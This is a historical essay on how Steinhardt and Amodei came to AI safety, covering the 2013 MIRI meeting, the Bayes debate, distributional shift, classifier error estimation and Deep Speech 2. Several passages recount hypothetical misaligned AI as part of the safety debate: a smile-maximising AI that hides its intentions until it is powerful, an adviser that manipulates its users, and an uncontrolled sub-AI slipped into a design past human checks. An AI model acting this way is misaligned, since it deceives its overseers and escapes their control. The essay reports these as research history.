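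From 3 to 24 April 2013, Steinhardt took part in a MIRI workshop in Berkeley with eleven other people, including Christiano and Yudkowsky. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the results as an improved version of Christiano's reflection principle, the paper on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, and progress on how a self-modifying system could trust its successor. It does not credit particular results to Steinhardt. It lists him at no other workshop, whereas Christiano attended five before June 2016. Steinhardt had spent three weeks at the workshop, so he knew MIRI's work first-hand when he, Amodei and Karnofsky talked with MIRI about its strategy that October.

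He had a more lasting tie to the rationalist community through teaching. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, Steinhardt created the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition in 2012 with Christiano, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. Each summer they invited 30 to 35 mathematically gifted teenagers for two weeks to learn about machine learning and cognitive biases. The instructors also introduced them to effective altruism without pressing them to join. Steinhardt taught machine learning and graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

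The Future of Life Institute recommended an $88,050 grant for the summer school from the programme that Musk had funded. The institute's grant record, *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition*, lists Steinhardt as primary investigator. The proposal was to train thoughtful, safety-conscious people before they became AI researchers, and to present AI safety research as a leading career choice. Steinhardt evidently cared enough about AI safety to recruit people to it.

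In January 2014 Steinhardt gave MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, the advice about poorly engineered systems described in the opening section. According to MIRI's notes, he also said that he didn't believe all of MIRI's claims about self-improving AI but still thought the safety of autonomous systems was really important. He disagreed with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. He did not expect decision theory to be relevant, and he was not convinced that anyone needed to prove systems safe.

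Steinhardt wanted a sliding scale from the AI systems of 2014 to those of a few decades later, so that researchers could work through increasingly difficult problems. His choice of problems hardly depended on whether human-level AI was 20 or 100 years away, because he could already see the next obstacle. Muehlhauser objected that an AI able to improve itself is a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, since nobody can simply test it, switch it off and adjust it. Steinhardt had already conceded that work on the easier problems might prove useless for the harder ones, but he still thought starting with them was more promising.

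Of the obstacles Steinhardt named, he was firmest about specification. He said computer scientists were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but that writing a formal requirement that captures what people intuitively want is much harder. He also said he would steer some researchers towards the problem of values, perhaps through moral philosophy, though he admitted he had not thought enough about it. He gave the problem of values a central place in an essay 17 months later.

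### The argument about Bayes

Yudkowsky's posts had made Bayesianism close to official doctrine on LessWrong about how to reason. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing the evidence, called a prior, and then revises it by Bayes's theorem. A frequentist instead looks for methods with a guarantee about their errors, whichever hypothesis is true. Steinhardt had once shared the site's Bayesianism, but he attacked it there in February 2014.

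In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt (2014) wrote that two years earlier he had been sure he had knockdown arguments for Bayesian methods, and that seeing this certainty give way to "one of many imperfect models of reality" had been life-altering. He had already written a balanced essay on Bayesian and frequentist statistics. This deliberately one-sided essay went through eleven "myths" about the superiority of Bayes.

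Steinhardt began with two theorems that Bayesians often cite. The Dutch book argument is that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Steinhardt replied that he would rather his beliefs match reality than be perfectly consistent. He compared the argument to stopping a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars to check that no subset of the trades could lose money. The complete class theorem is that for every non-Bayesian method, some Bayesian method does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt accepted this but pointed out that the theorem doesn't help find the better method, and that many Bayesian methods are terrible.

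His main example was online learning. Suppose a gambler can see how $n$ other people bet before each of $T$ horse races. The gambler splits a stake among their bets according to a weight for each person, and after every race shrinks the weights of those who did badly:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{-\eta \ell_i},$$

where $\ell_i$ is person $i$'s loss, between £0 and £1, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights shrink. In a standard version of the result, with a well-chosen $\eta$, the gambler's average loss per race exceeds that of the best bettor by at most

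$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}}.$$

With a billion other bettors, this comes to about 10 pence after 1,000 races and about 3 pence after 10,000. The number of bettors can be enormous because only its logarithm affects the result. The result doesn't depend on how the winners are determined, so it holds even if somebody fixes the races to hurt the gambler. But the gambler is compared with the best bettor, so if all billion do badly, the gambler will too.

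Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Bayesianism was a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox, and that whenever a frequentist method worked, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He also argued that a principle that produces Dutch books must give some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power. Steinhardt thought this was the wrong test, because a person with limited time needs to know which method to use, and frequentists could often tell them. The two were partly addressing different questions, since Yudkowsky was describing an ideal reasoner and Steinhardt was describing what a statistician can do. Steinhardt's argument is more useful to anyone who has to decide whether a particular classifier is safe to use.

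Yudkowsky also gave the example of a self-improving AI that tries to maximise smiles. While it is weak, it makes people happy. Once it is clever enough, it hides its intentions, and eventually it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. He called this the Context Change Problem, and he doubted that any guarantee based on the AI's earlier good behaviour could still hold after the context changed.

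Steinhardt answered that an agent anywhere near human intelligence would cope with a change of context. That reply misses the point, because the AI in the story understands its new situation and its goal is still to produce smiles. He also sketched a solution in which the AI can always ask its programmers what to do for a tiny penalty, perhaps 0.001 units of utility, so that it asks while it is seriously unsure and gradually acts more on its own. In a passage he introduced as mostly meaningless rambling, he wrote that with no assumptions at all, moving a speck of dust might blow up the universe, so people have to decide which assumptions they are willing to make. He thought Bayesians overlooked this question by treating a prior as the answer.

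### Building an AI as carefully as a bridge

On 24 June 2015 Steinhardt published *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (Steinhardt, 2015), a long blog essay addressed mainly to other AI researchers. He asked whether AI deserves the same safety engineering as other technologies, such as bridges, and whether it also needs precautions beyond the usual ones. He answered yes to the first question and, more tentatively, yes to the second. He expected AI to be good for humanity on balance and did not want to sound alarmist.

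He thought machine learning researchers were good programmers whose field had not yet learned how to engineer the models that their programs produce. These models tended to have four faults:

- Opaque: a model may have hundreds of thousands of parameters, so it is hard to see how it arrives at a prediction. Tracing individual mistakes takes a lot of effort even when the system does something narrow.
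- Monolithic: a model has no separate parts that an engineer can check or replace. Chaining several smaller models together can be even worse, because a change to one alters the inputs of the next.
- Fragile: a model can fail badly when the data change. Steinhardt took an example from Hal Daumé III and Daniel Marcu, whose program for recognising names in text was 92 per cent accurate on one dataset and 58 per cent accurate on another that looked similar. Its error rate had risen from 8 per cent to 42 per cent.
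- Poorly understood: researchers had few practical ways to predict whether a model that works in one situation will work in another. Steinhardt kept this apart from opacity because someone could understand a model's present workings and still not know how it will behave somewhere new.

He thought few machine learning researchers would have disputed this list, but very little work was going into addressing these faults compared with making systems more capable.

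He set a much higher bar for the question about extra precautions. He left systems that harm a few people to the courts and considered only harm to a large part of the world's population. He described five ways this could happen. A small group could use AI to hack cars and other connected devices and turn them into weapons. Terrorists or governments could build cheap autonomous drones, which are hard to defend against. A highly capable AI could gain power and pursue too narrow a goal. Automation could destroy jobs faster than governments can respond. People could hand so much of government and the economy to systems they do not understand that they lose control of both.

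Steinhardt considered each of these unlikely but not implausible. He argued that the total risk could still be large, and that several "near-misses" might point to some underlying reason why AI is dangerous. The first argument is sound, but the second is weaker because most of the cases were scenarios he had imagined, and anyone can imagine more.

### Why facts are easier to learn than values

Steinhardt gave several reasons why AI might be harder to control than a bridge. A bridge has only a few functions, mainly to stay up, so engineers can learn much of what they need by measuring properties such as the strength of its steel. An AI may have far more functions, and it may carry them out in ways its designers did not think of. It may also improve too quickly for trial and error.

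His most original argument was that an AI will eventually discover its false beliefs by making wrong predictions, but may never get evidence that its values are wrong. For example, if the office robot from *Concrete Problems* overestimates the length of a corridor, it hits the wall and learns. But if it values an empty desk more than the owner's notes, it throws the notes away and sees exactly the empty desk it predicted, so nothing shows it that its values are wrong. Steinhardt concluded that this difference is fundamental and does not depend on the techniques of 2015.

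Steinhardt argued that the owner's complaints would be unreliable labels for the owner's values, because people are often mistaken about what they value, act immorally and change their minds over time. Even a carefully labelled dataset would therefore contain systematic errors. He still rejected the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis, but he noted that the difficulty of learning values often leads to similar conclusions. That difficulty also makes his earlier reply to Yudkowsky seem hasty, because greater intelligence would help the smile-maximising AI learn facts but might not improve its values.

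He then listed five kinds of research that could begin at once:

1. Develop ways for AI to learn values instead of having programmers write them in by hand. One existing approach was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour.
2. Improve weakly supervised learning, in which the data give only indirect or unreliable evidence about the thing to be learned. He particularly wanted guarantees under assumptions that people understand.
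3. Find out how to state formal requirements for AI and verify them. He didn't know, for example, what language anyone could use to state formally that a speech recogniser transcribes speech correctly.
4. Make an AI's reasoning transparent, especially when it reaches a decision through many steps.
5. Study particular risks in detail, with help from economists, security experts and others.

In the essay, Steinhardt drew on both sides of the argument over AI risk, citing Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI's research agenda alongside work on domain adaptation and robust optimisation. He also cited three essays by Christiano, one of them for a proposal about transparency. He called the agendas of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute a big step in the right direction but did not necessarily endorse either, and he wanted more arguments from academics who knew machine learning. The seven people he thanked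 for comments on a draft included Christiano, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Nate Soares of MIRI and Steinhardt's supervisor, Liang, so people close to MIRI read the essay before most machine learning researchers did.

*Concrete Problems* covers only some of these concerns. It addresses fragile and poorly understood models in its discussion of distributional shift, and briefly mentions opacity, unemployment, and the deliberate misuse of AI in a list of related problems.

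### Assuming less

Amodei and colleagues don't say who wrote their discussion of distributional shift, but there is good reason to think Steinhardt wrote much of it. The discussion cites at least five works by Liang, including one co-written with Steinhardt. It also draws on a paper by D. Sculley and others on the hidden difficulties of maintaining machine learning systems, which Steinhardt had used in his essay to explain why models are monolithic. The passages on speech recognition are closer to Amodei's work.

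The discussion begins with a model that learns from data with one distribution, $p_0$, and then meets another, $p^*$. Usually the designer has plenty of labelled examples from $p_0$ and few or none from $p^*$. One common approach is to assume that only the inputs change, so that any given input $x$ still leads to each answer $y$ with the same probability:

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x).$$

The designer can then weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that a kind of room that is twice as common in the new building counts twice as much. But if the new building is very different, a few examples get enormous weights and the estimates become useless. Worse, nobody can test the assumption without labels from the new building, so a system that relies on it may fail without anyone noticing.

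Another approach is to use a family of models large enough to contain the truth, but reality is often more complicated than any model in the family. Amodei and colleagues point out that even the family of all computer programs does not remove the problem, because a finite amount of data can only identify fairly short programs. Steinhardt had discussed learning over all computer programs at some length in his post against Bayes, which is another reason to suspect that he contributed to this passage.

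A partially specified model avoids some of this by making assumptions about only part of the situation. Let $x$ be the number of pieces of rubbish in a room and $y$ the minutes the robot needs to clear them, with

$$y = w^* x + v, \qquad E[v \mid x] = 0.$$

Here $w^*$ is the true time per piece and $v$ is everything else that affects the time. The designer assumes only that $v$ averages zero for every amount of rubbish. It need not follow a bell curve, and it can vary far more in dirty rooms than in clean ones. If the designer guesses $w$ minutes per piece, the average squared error is

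$$E[(y - wx)^2] = (w^* - w)^2\,E[x^2] + E[v^2].$$

The term that mixes $x$ and $v$ is zero because $v$ averages zero whatever $x$ is. So the error is smallest at $w = w^*$, both in an office with five pieces per room and in a factory with fifty. If the true value is three minutes per piece, a designer with enough data from the office will find it and can use it in the factory.

This partly answers the question Steinhardt had raised in his reply to Yudkowsky about which assumptions people are willing to make. The remaining assumption can still be false. If the robot's battery runs low in very dirty rooms, $v$ no longer averages zero there, and three minutes per piece will be too optimistic. Economists had used such models for decades. Amodei and colleagues called them promising for machine learning but were unsure whether they would work in complex situations or only simple ones.

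### Marking three classifiers without an answer key

Steinhardt and Liang applied the same idea to the more modest goal of estimating how often a system is wrong in a new environment, which is valuable to know even if the system may be unable to give good answers there. Doing this from unlabelled data is called unsupervised risk estimation, a problem Pinar Donmez and others introduced in 2010. Steinhardt and Liang made what Kumar calls a three-view assumption, roughly that the evidence about each case comes in three parts that are independent once the true answer is fixed. Kumar calls it quite a surprising result that this was enough to estimate the error accurately, even when the new data could be completely different from the old.

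A simple version uses three classifiers, A, B and C. Each labels objects in the office $+1$ for rubbish or $-1$ for something to keep. Half the objects are rubbish, and each classifier is equally likely to mislabel either kind. The classifiers' correlations with the truth are $a$, $b$ and $c$, which are 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for random guessing. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the correlation between any two classifiers is the product of their correlations with the truth.

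Nobody knows the truth, but anyone can count how often the classifiers agree. Suppose A and B agree on 74 per cent of objects, A and C on 70 per cent, and B and C on 65 per cent. A correlation here is twice the rate of agreement minus 1, so

$$ab = 0.48, \qquad ac = 0.40, \qquad bc = 0.30.$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only $a$:

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{ab \cdot ac}{bc}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.40}{0.30}} = 0.8.$$

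Accuracy is $(1 + a)/2$, so A is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives $b = 0.6$ and $c = 0.5$, or accuracies of 80 and 75 per cent. If A was 97 per cent accurate in the old office, its owners now know that it has become less accurate, without anyone having labelled objects in the new one.

Two classifiers would not be enough, because $ab = 0.48$ could be $0.8 \times 0.6$ or $0.96 \times 0.5$. Even with three, the agreement rates would be the same if all three were wrong as often as they are now right, so the designer has to assume that they do better than guessing.

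Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose A and B learned from the same photographs and have the same weakness in poor light. Each is right only 70 per cent of the time, and on 25 per cent of objects they are wrong together. They then agree on 90 per cent of objects, a correlation of 0.8, while independent errors would have given 0.16. C is right 75 per cent of the time and errs independently of both, so its correlation with each is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. The formula now gives

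$$a = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.2}} \approx 0.89,$$

which would make A about 95 per cent accurate, and B too. For C it gives about 61 per cent. The method has mistaken agreement for accuracy, and it ranks the best of the three classifiers last.

The designer could not discover this from the three agreement rates, because three unknowns can fit three numbers exactly. A fourth classifier, D, would help. If the errors are independent, the correlation between A and B times the correlation between C and D should equal the correlation between A and C times the correlation between B and D. If A and B share a weakness, these products will usually differ. But adding classifiers doesn't help if they all have the same weakness. If they all use the same camera, they would all label the room clean when the dirt is under the rug, and they could still pass every check on their agreement.

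## How did Dario Amodei come to AI safety?

Amodei was a biophysicist until 2014. In August 2016 he explained how he had become interested in AI safety, starting with the speech recognisers he had trained at Baidu. They were almost as good as people on clear speech but terrible on speech unlike their training data. But he had already spent much of a day arguing with Yudkowsky about dangerous AI in October 2013, a year before he worked in machine learning. He expected then that a capable AI would understand the limits of its own parts, and the speech recognisers later gave him a reason to doubt it.

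### Every cell in a patch of retina

As a teenager, Amodei cared about little except mathematics and physics, according to a Big Technology profile (2025). In March 2003, while at Caltech, he scolded his fellow students in the student newspaper for opposing the Iraq war in principle but doing nothing about it. Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD* lists his undergraduate university as Stanford, so he presumably transferred. He went on to Princeton for theoretical physics but turned towards biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006. Within four years, a new treatment allowed doctors to cure 95 per cent of cases of the illness, which had previously killed half its patients.

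Amodei worked on the retina in Michael Berry's laboratory. Stephanie Palmer, who was at Princeton at the same time, told Big Technology that he cared less about the eye itself than about seeing what every cell in a complete population of neurons was doing. Existing instruments picked up too little of the signal, so he helped invent a better sensor. His thesis on the collective behaviour of neural circuits won a Hertz Thesis Prize in 2011.

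The theory came from statistical physics. In any brief window of time, a cell in the retina either fires, $\sigma_i = 1$, or stays silent, $\sigma_i = 0$. With 120 cells there are $2^{120}$ possible patterns, about $10^{36}$, and no experiment lasts long enough to see more than a tiny fraction of them. But a physicist can measure how often each cell fires and how often each pair fires together, and then use the least structured model that reproduces those measurements:

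$$P(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i \sigma_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i \sigma_j\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ sets how readily cell $i$ fires, $J_{ij}$ sets how strongly cells $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For 120 cells the model has 7,260 adjustable numbers, which a laboratory can estimate from a long recording. In "Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons" (2014), Gašper Tkačik, Amodei, Berry and three others tested such models on salamander retinas responding to films of natural scenes. For groups of 40 or more cells, the model had to include how many cells fired at once as well as the pairwise terms.

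Nobody had designed this neural network, and Amodei learned about it by measuring more of it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he connected his and his co-founders' empirical approach to AI safety with their training in physics and other natural sciences. The connection is plausible, though he made it while explaining what set his company apart from others.

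### Ten thousand dollars for vaccines

The earliest record of how Amodei thought about doing good is *My donation for 2009*, a guest post about his charitable giving that he wrote in June 2010 for the blog of GiveWell, which Karnofsky had co-founded. Amodei explained that he had been giving money to organisations in poor countries since 2006 and had found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. He had $10,000 to give and was choosing between VillageReach, which improved the delivery of vaccines to children, and Stop TB, which paid for tuberculosis treatment.

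GiveWell estimated that VillageReach averted an infant death for about $545 and that Stop TB averted a death for $150 to $750. Amodei thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, so by his own values Stop TB was two to three times as cost-effective. He gave the money to VillageReach anyway. He expected complicated undertakings to go wrong by default, and he could check nearly every step of VillageReach's work, including whether the vaccines reached the clinics, whether they stayed cold, and whether vaccination rates went up. Stop TB gave its drugs to governments, and he couldn't see what happened after that.

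In a post about vaccines, Amodei preferred a short chain of steps that he could check to a longer one with a better calculated result. He later judged arguments about AI in much the same way, though the post is only limited evidence of how he thinks. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he warned against long chains of reasoning that never get tied back to reality.

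The post also shows that Amodei knew Karnofsky well before either of them had a professional reason to discuss AI. GiveWell's staff had several long conversations with Amodei about the donation, and Fortune (2025) reports that he and Karnofsky were roommates at some point. Both took part in a discussion of how academic science works and how to improve it, and GiveWell's *December 2, 2012 meeting about meta-research* (2012) lists Christiano and Steinhardt among the nine participants. Three of the six *Concrete Problems* authors had therefore met at least three and a half years before the paper. GiveWell (2014) lists Amodei as a scientific adviser in notes of a conversation about science policy, so he seems to have advised Karnofsky on science in general as well as on AI.

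### A day with Yudkowsky

Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei took their complaints to MIRI on 27 October 2013. Karnofsky wanted to know whether anyone needed to build safety into an AI from the ground up, whether MIRI should try harder to involve academics, and whether its research agenda was any good. They spent most of the day on the first two questions.

In the transcript from Open Philanthropy, Amodei begins with perception. He grants that nobody was designing vision systems with safety in mind and that nobody could see exactly how such a system classifies things. But he doubts that this would make an AI dangerous, because an AI with such a module would probably be able to understand the module and its limitations. He imagines that Google might, within 10 or 20 years, build a system that sees about as well as people do, and asks whether Yudkowsky would put it inside a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's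 term for an advanced AI that is reliably good for humanity. Yudkowsky says he basically would, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the module only reported on the world. He is much more nervous about learned parts that choose actions, especially if they also help the AI rewrite itself.

They disagreed more sharply about goals. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces, which he used again on LessWrong the following February. Amodei thought such an AI would be very strange, because it would need a detailed model of what makes people happy in order to make them smile, yet its designers had given it an absurdly crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fully understand the difference between happiness and a smile. The programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood, because they had only seen how it behaved while it was weak.

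Amodei then suggested that many of the AIs capable of ending the world would first fail because of false beliefs about the world, so safety and working properly would tend to go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but he saw no reason why a working AI would have to be safe. According to MIRI's published summary, Amodei and Steinhardt thought failures like the smiling faces were implausible.

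Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. A system with an accurate picture of the world can still pursue the wrong objective, which is how side effects and reward hacking arise in *Concrete Problems*. Amodei was a lead author, so he had evidently come to take this kind of failure more seriously, at least in a milder form.

Steinhardt spent more of the meeting on statistics, and he and Yudkowsky went over much of what they would later argue about statistical guarantees. He also thought that methods based on logic were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. When he asked why values should be more fragile than beliefs, Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" only against beliefs. Steinhardt got this contrast from Yudkowsky and made it central to his essay of June 2015.

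### Could people stay in the loop?

Karnofsky questioned the assumption behind much of this, that somebody would have to write down a goal for an AI and let it pursue that goal on its own. He thought people would first build AI that works more like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to someone else. He agreed that the philosophical problems were real, but thought better AI tools would make them much easier to solve.

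Amodei listed three ways an AI might come to act on human values. Its designers could give it a goal that represents those values correctly. The AI could keep explaining its plans to people and learn from their reactions. Or its design could develop in small steps that never take it far from the way people think. Yudkowsky thought the first was the place to start, and he expected that an AI relying on people's reactions would manipulate them.

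Amodei proposed limiting the AI's opportunities for manipulation. Google Maps calculates a new route from the driver's current location and needs to remember very little about the old one. A more powerful planner might also forget nearly everything between questions, and its designers could limit the rounds of feedback before they changed it substantially. Yudkowsky objected that whatever led the AI to manipulate people the first time would do so again after the reset. Amodei then refined his view of the danger: he thought an AI becomes dangerous when its plans include how people will respond to what it tells them. That still left open how to build a useful adviser that doesn't take its listeners into account.

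In the most revealing example, Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to design a facility for making proteins that people could use to cure malaria. The design includes a second, small AI labeled something like "malaria cure efficiency enhancer". Amodei thought people could catch it by asking the first AI to predict what would happen with and without that part. The two predictions would eventually diverge, since only one includes an extra AI that nobody controls. Yudkowsky answered that the explanation might be too complicated to follow. Somebody might also have limited the AI to predicting one year ahead, believing this was safer, and the predictions would then stop before the difference appeared.

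By this point, Amodei thought they had found the "linchpin" of their disagreement, which was how hard it would be to see what an AI is doing internally and how hard people would try. Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He thought that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Steinhardt thought safe advisory AI was harder to get right than Amodei supposed, but not as close to impossible as Yudkowsky believed.

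Amodei was not yet speaking as a machine learning researcher, and he told the others that Steinhardt knew the field better than he did. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out, it was Steinhardt who corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky also described a hypothetical case he had once written for a book chapter, in which a bank's neural network has no data on applicants' race but turns down Black applicants because it relies on something that correlates with race. He said that something similar had since happened, and Amodei answered that this didn't surprise him at all. So Amodei had heard about racial bias in an opaque classifier almost two years before Google Photos made the subject famous.

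### Who should work on the problem?

After lunch the argument was mostly about academics. Yudkowsky said that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI hardly ever asked how their own designs could fail, and he expected academics to do no better. Amodei thought this was circular, because Yudkowsky's evidence of his own rare skills came from a subject that almost nobody else had studied and whose importance was part of the debate. Amodei asked for an example from any other field and didn't get a convincing one.

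Karnofsky and Amodei also expected people in power to take a well-explained danger seriously. Amodei pointed out that NASA took the risk from asteroids seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had for a time refused to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky granted that officials could see the danger in biotechnology but thought they could not understand the danger in AI. Karnofsky argued that the problem was in any case too big for MIRI and had to become an academic field like string theory.

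Near the end, Yudkowsky said he had to state a problem crisply and do perhaps half or more of the work on it before anyone else would take it up. Amodei told him this was the wrong thing to attempt. He said that if MIRI explained the problem and why it mattered in ordinary English, other researchers were smart enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky thought this was possible but didn't expect it to be true, and he pointed out that trying it would mean giving something up.

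*Concrete Problems* is close to the experiment that Amodei proposed that afternoon. It describes five problems largely in plain English, argues that they matter, and leaves most of the formal work to its readers. Steinhardt had taken the same side in the discussion, so the idea wasn't Amodei's alone. The resemblance is still the clearest sign that the 2013 argument influenced the paper, because Amodei recommended this method long before he worked on speech recognition.

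### Why he left biology

Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school at the time of the meeting. He used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to study the proteins in cells. Big Technology reports that he studied proteins in and around tumours to detect cancer that had spread. In 2025 he recalled that the complexity of such problems "felt like it was beyond human scale". He thought that understanding it all would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and AI seemed to him the only technology that could do the work of so many.

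He gave Wiblin a somewhat different reason in 2017. He had long wanted to understand intelligence and had gone into biophysics to study it in the brain. By the end of his postdoctoral work, AI had started to succeed, and building parts of an intelligence looked like a better way to understand it than "studying the messiness of the brain". He also said helping to cure a disease was worthwhile, but that AI went more to the root of people's problems.

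The two accounts are compatible, though his emphasis shifted from curiosity in 2017 to medicine in 2025. The earlier account probably better explains why he changed fields, because by 2025 he was responding to critics who called him a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down, and he answered them with the years of medical progress that had come too late for his father. But his medical motive was older than that criticism, since he was giving money for health care in poor countries from 2006.

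Amodei considered founding a company or working at Google, then applied to Baidu, where Andrew Ng had a budget of $100 million for AI. The team was unsure about an applicant from biology. Greg Diamos, one of its early members, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014.

### Twelve thousand hours of speech

Baidu's researchers published "Deep Speech 2" in December 2015. Amodei's name comes first only because the authors are listed alphabetically, but according to Wiblin, he helped lead the project.

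Older speech recognisers were chains of separate parts, such as a model of individual sounds and a pronunciation dictionary, and specialists had to design many of them by hand. Deep Speech 2 replaced most of the chain with one large neural network that turns sound into letters. The team trained the English version on 11,940 hours of transcribed speech and the Mandarin version on 9,400 hours.

The transcripts state which words somebody spoke but not when each letter begins and ends. The network deals with this by cutting the recording into short slices. For each slice, it divides a probability of 1 among 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a blank. To read off a result, the system merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so that "cc–aa–t" becomes "cat". Many sequences give the same text, and the probability of the text is the sum over all of them:

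$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{audio}) = \sum_{\pi \to \text{text}} \; \prod_t p_t(\pi_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is a sequence that reduces to the text, and $p_t(\pi_t)$ is the probability that the network gives to the sequence's symbol in slice $t$. Suppose there are two slices, and in each the network gives 0.6 to the letter "a" and 0.4 to the blank. The sequences "aa", "a–" and "–a" all reduce to "a", so the probability of "a" is $0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84$. Training adjusts the network to make the correct transcripts more probable. A separate language model then helps to select between phrases that sound alike.

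The usual measure of success is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. For comparison, the team paid people online to transcribe the same recordings and kept the better of two attempts.

| English speech | Deep Speech 2, errors | People, errors |
|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 5.3% | 5.8% |
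| American and Canadian accents | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| British and other Commonwealth accents | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| Continental European accents | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| Indian accents | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Recordings in noisy places | 21.8% | 11.8% |

The system beat the people on clear speech. It did clearly worse than they did with most accents and in noisy places, where it made nearly twice as many mistakes. The figures for Indian accents are harder to interpret because the people did just as badly, perhaps because they weren't used to the accents either.

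More training data reduced errors on both ordinary and noisy recordings. With 120 hours of speech, the error rate was 29.2 per cent on ordinary recordings and 51.0 per cent on noisy ones. With 1,200 hours the rates fell to 13.8 and 23.0 per cent, and with 12,000 hours to 8.5 and 13.6 per cent. Larger networks also did better. Amodei told Big Technology that these "very smooth trends" made a big impression on him, and they led him to expect that AI would keep improving as long as people kept adding data and computing power.

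But more data did little to narrow the relative gap between noisy and ordinary speech, even though it improved the system on both. The error rate was 74 per cent higher on noisy speech with the smallest dataset, and still 61 per cent higher with one a hundred times as large.

### Mistakes with high confidence

High error rates are manageable if a system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. *Concrete Problems* reports that a speech recogniser trained on clean speech will do very poorly on noisy speech, yet often be highly confident in its mistakes. Amodei and his co-authors write that some of them had seen this while training such systems. They don't give names, but Amodei is the obvious candidate.

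The network has to divide its probability among the 29 symbols for every slice of audio, and none of them stands for an unfamiliar kind of sound. It could spread the probability evenly, but it learns to do so only for sounds that were ambiguous in training. If the training data included no noisy cafés, the network's output for one is largely accidental.

Suppose a speech recogniser assigns 95 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 words and, in a quiet room, gets 950 of them right. Its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. In the café, it still assigns 95 per cent confidence to each word but gets only 780 right. Anyone relying on that confidence would expect 50 mistakes instead of 220, and a person who checked only low-confidence words would catch none of the mistakes. *Concrete Problems* gives a more serious example, in which a medical system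 makes a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that it never refers the case to a doctor.

This is more or less the opposite of what Amodei had expected in 2013, when he assumed that an AI would understand the limits of its own perception. A speech recogniser is far simpler than the AI he was discussing then, so its failures don't refute him. But they do show that a system can perceive accurately without understanding those limits, and that designers would have to work to give it that understanding.

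### Advising Open Philanthropy

Amodei was thinking about calibration by the summer of 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a short investigation published that August, lists research areas that he and Steinhardt had highlighted as scientific advisers. It puts the learning of values first, as Steinhardt's essay had two months earlier, and the calibration of machine learning systems second. Steinhardt's essay hadn't listed calibration separately, so the item may have come from Amodei and his work on speech, though the list doesn't credit either of them individually.

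The investigation was for Open Philanthropy, whose staff had held "many informal conversations" with the two advisers about the future of AI. The version on Open Philanthropy's site also describes a worry of Amodei's that had little to do with accidents. Advanced AI might one day run much of a country's military strategy, and the mere expectation of this could frighten a rival and upset nuclear deterrence. He thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, though also among the hardest to do anything about. He was already thinking about very powerful systems, and the harm people might do with them, while he was working at Baidu on correcting errors in transcripts.

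### The account he gave in August 2016

In an interview two months after *Concrete Problems* came out, Amodei said he had gone into AI because of the advances in vision, speech and language, and had then noticed how brittle the systems were (Conn, 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*). For example, a speech recogniser trained on unaccented Americans in quiet surroundings performed well on similar speech but terribly on accents or noise.

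His next example was Google Photos, a photo-sorting application that had labelled Black people as gorillas. In 2017 he explained to Wiblin in more detail that most of the people in the training photographs were white, and that the photographs also included many animals. He said Google had anticipated such trouble to some extent, but the network did not flag that it was processing a kind of picture it had little training on. He treated this as a case of distributional shift.

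It was also a case of a wrong objective function. An ordinary image classifier learns by minimising

$$-\log p(\text{correct label}),$$

averaged over its training pictures. Only the probability of the correct label appears in this formula, so mistaking a person for a gorilla costs no more than mistaking one breed of dog for another. Amodei made a similar point when he said that the network didn't know the label was offensive. More varied photographs would have made the mistake rarer, but the system would still have treated it as an ordinary one.

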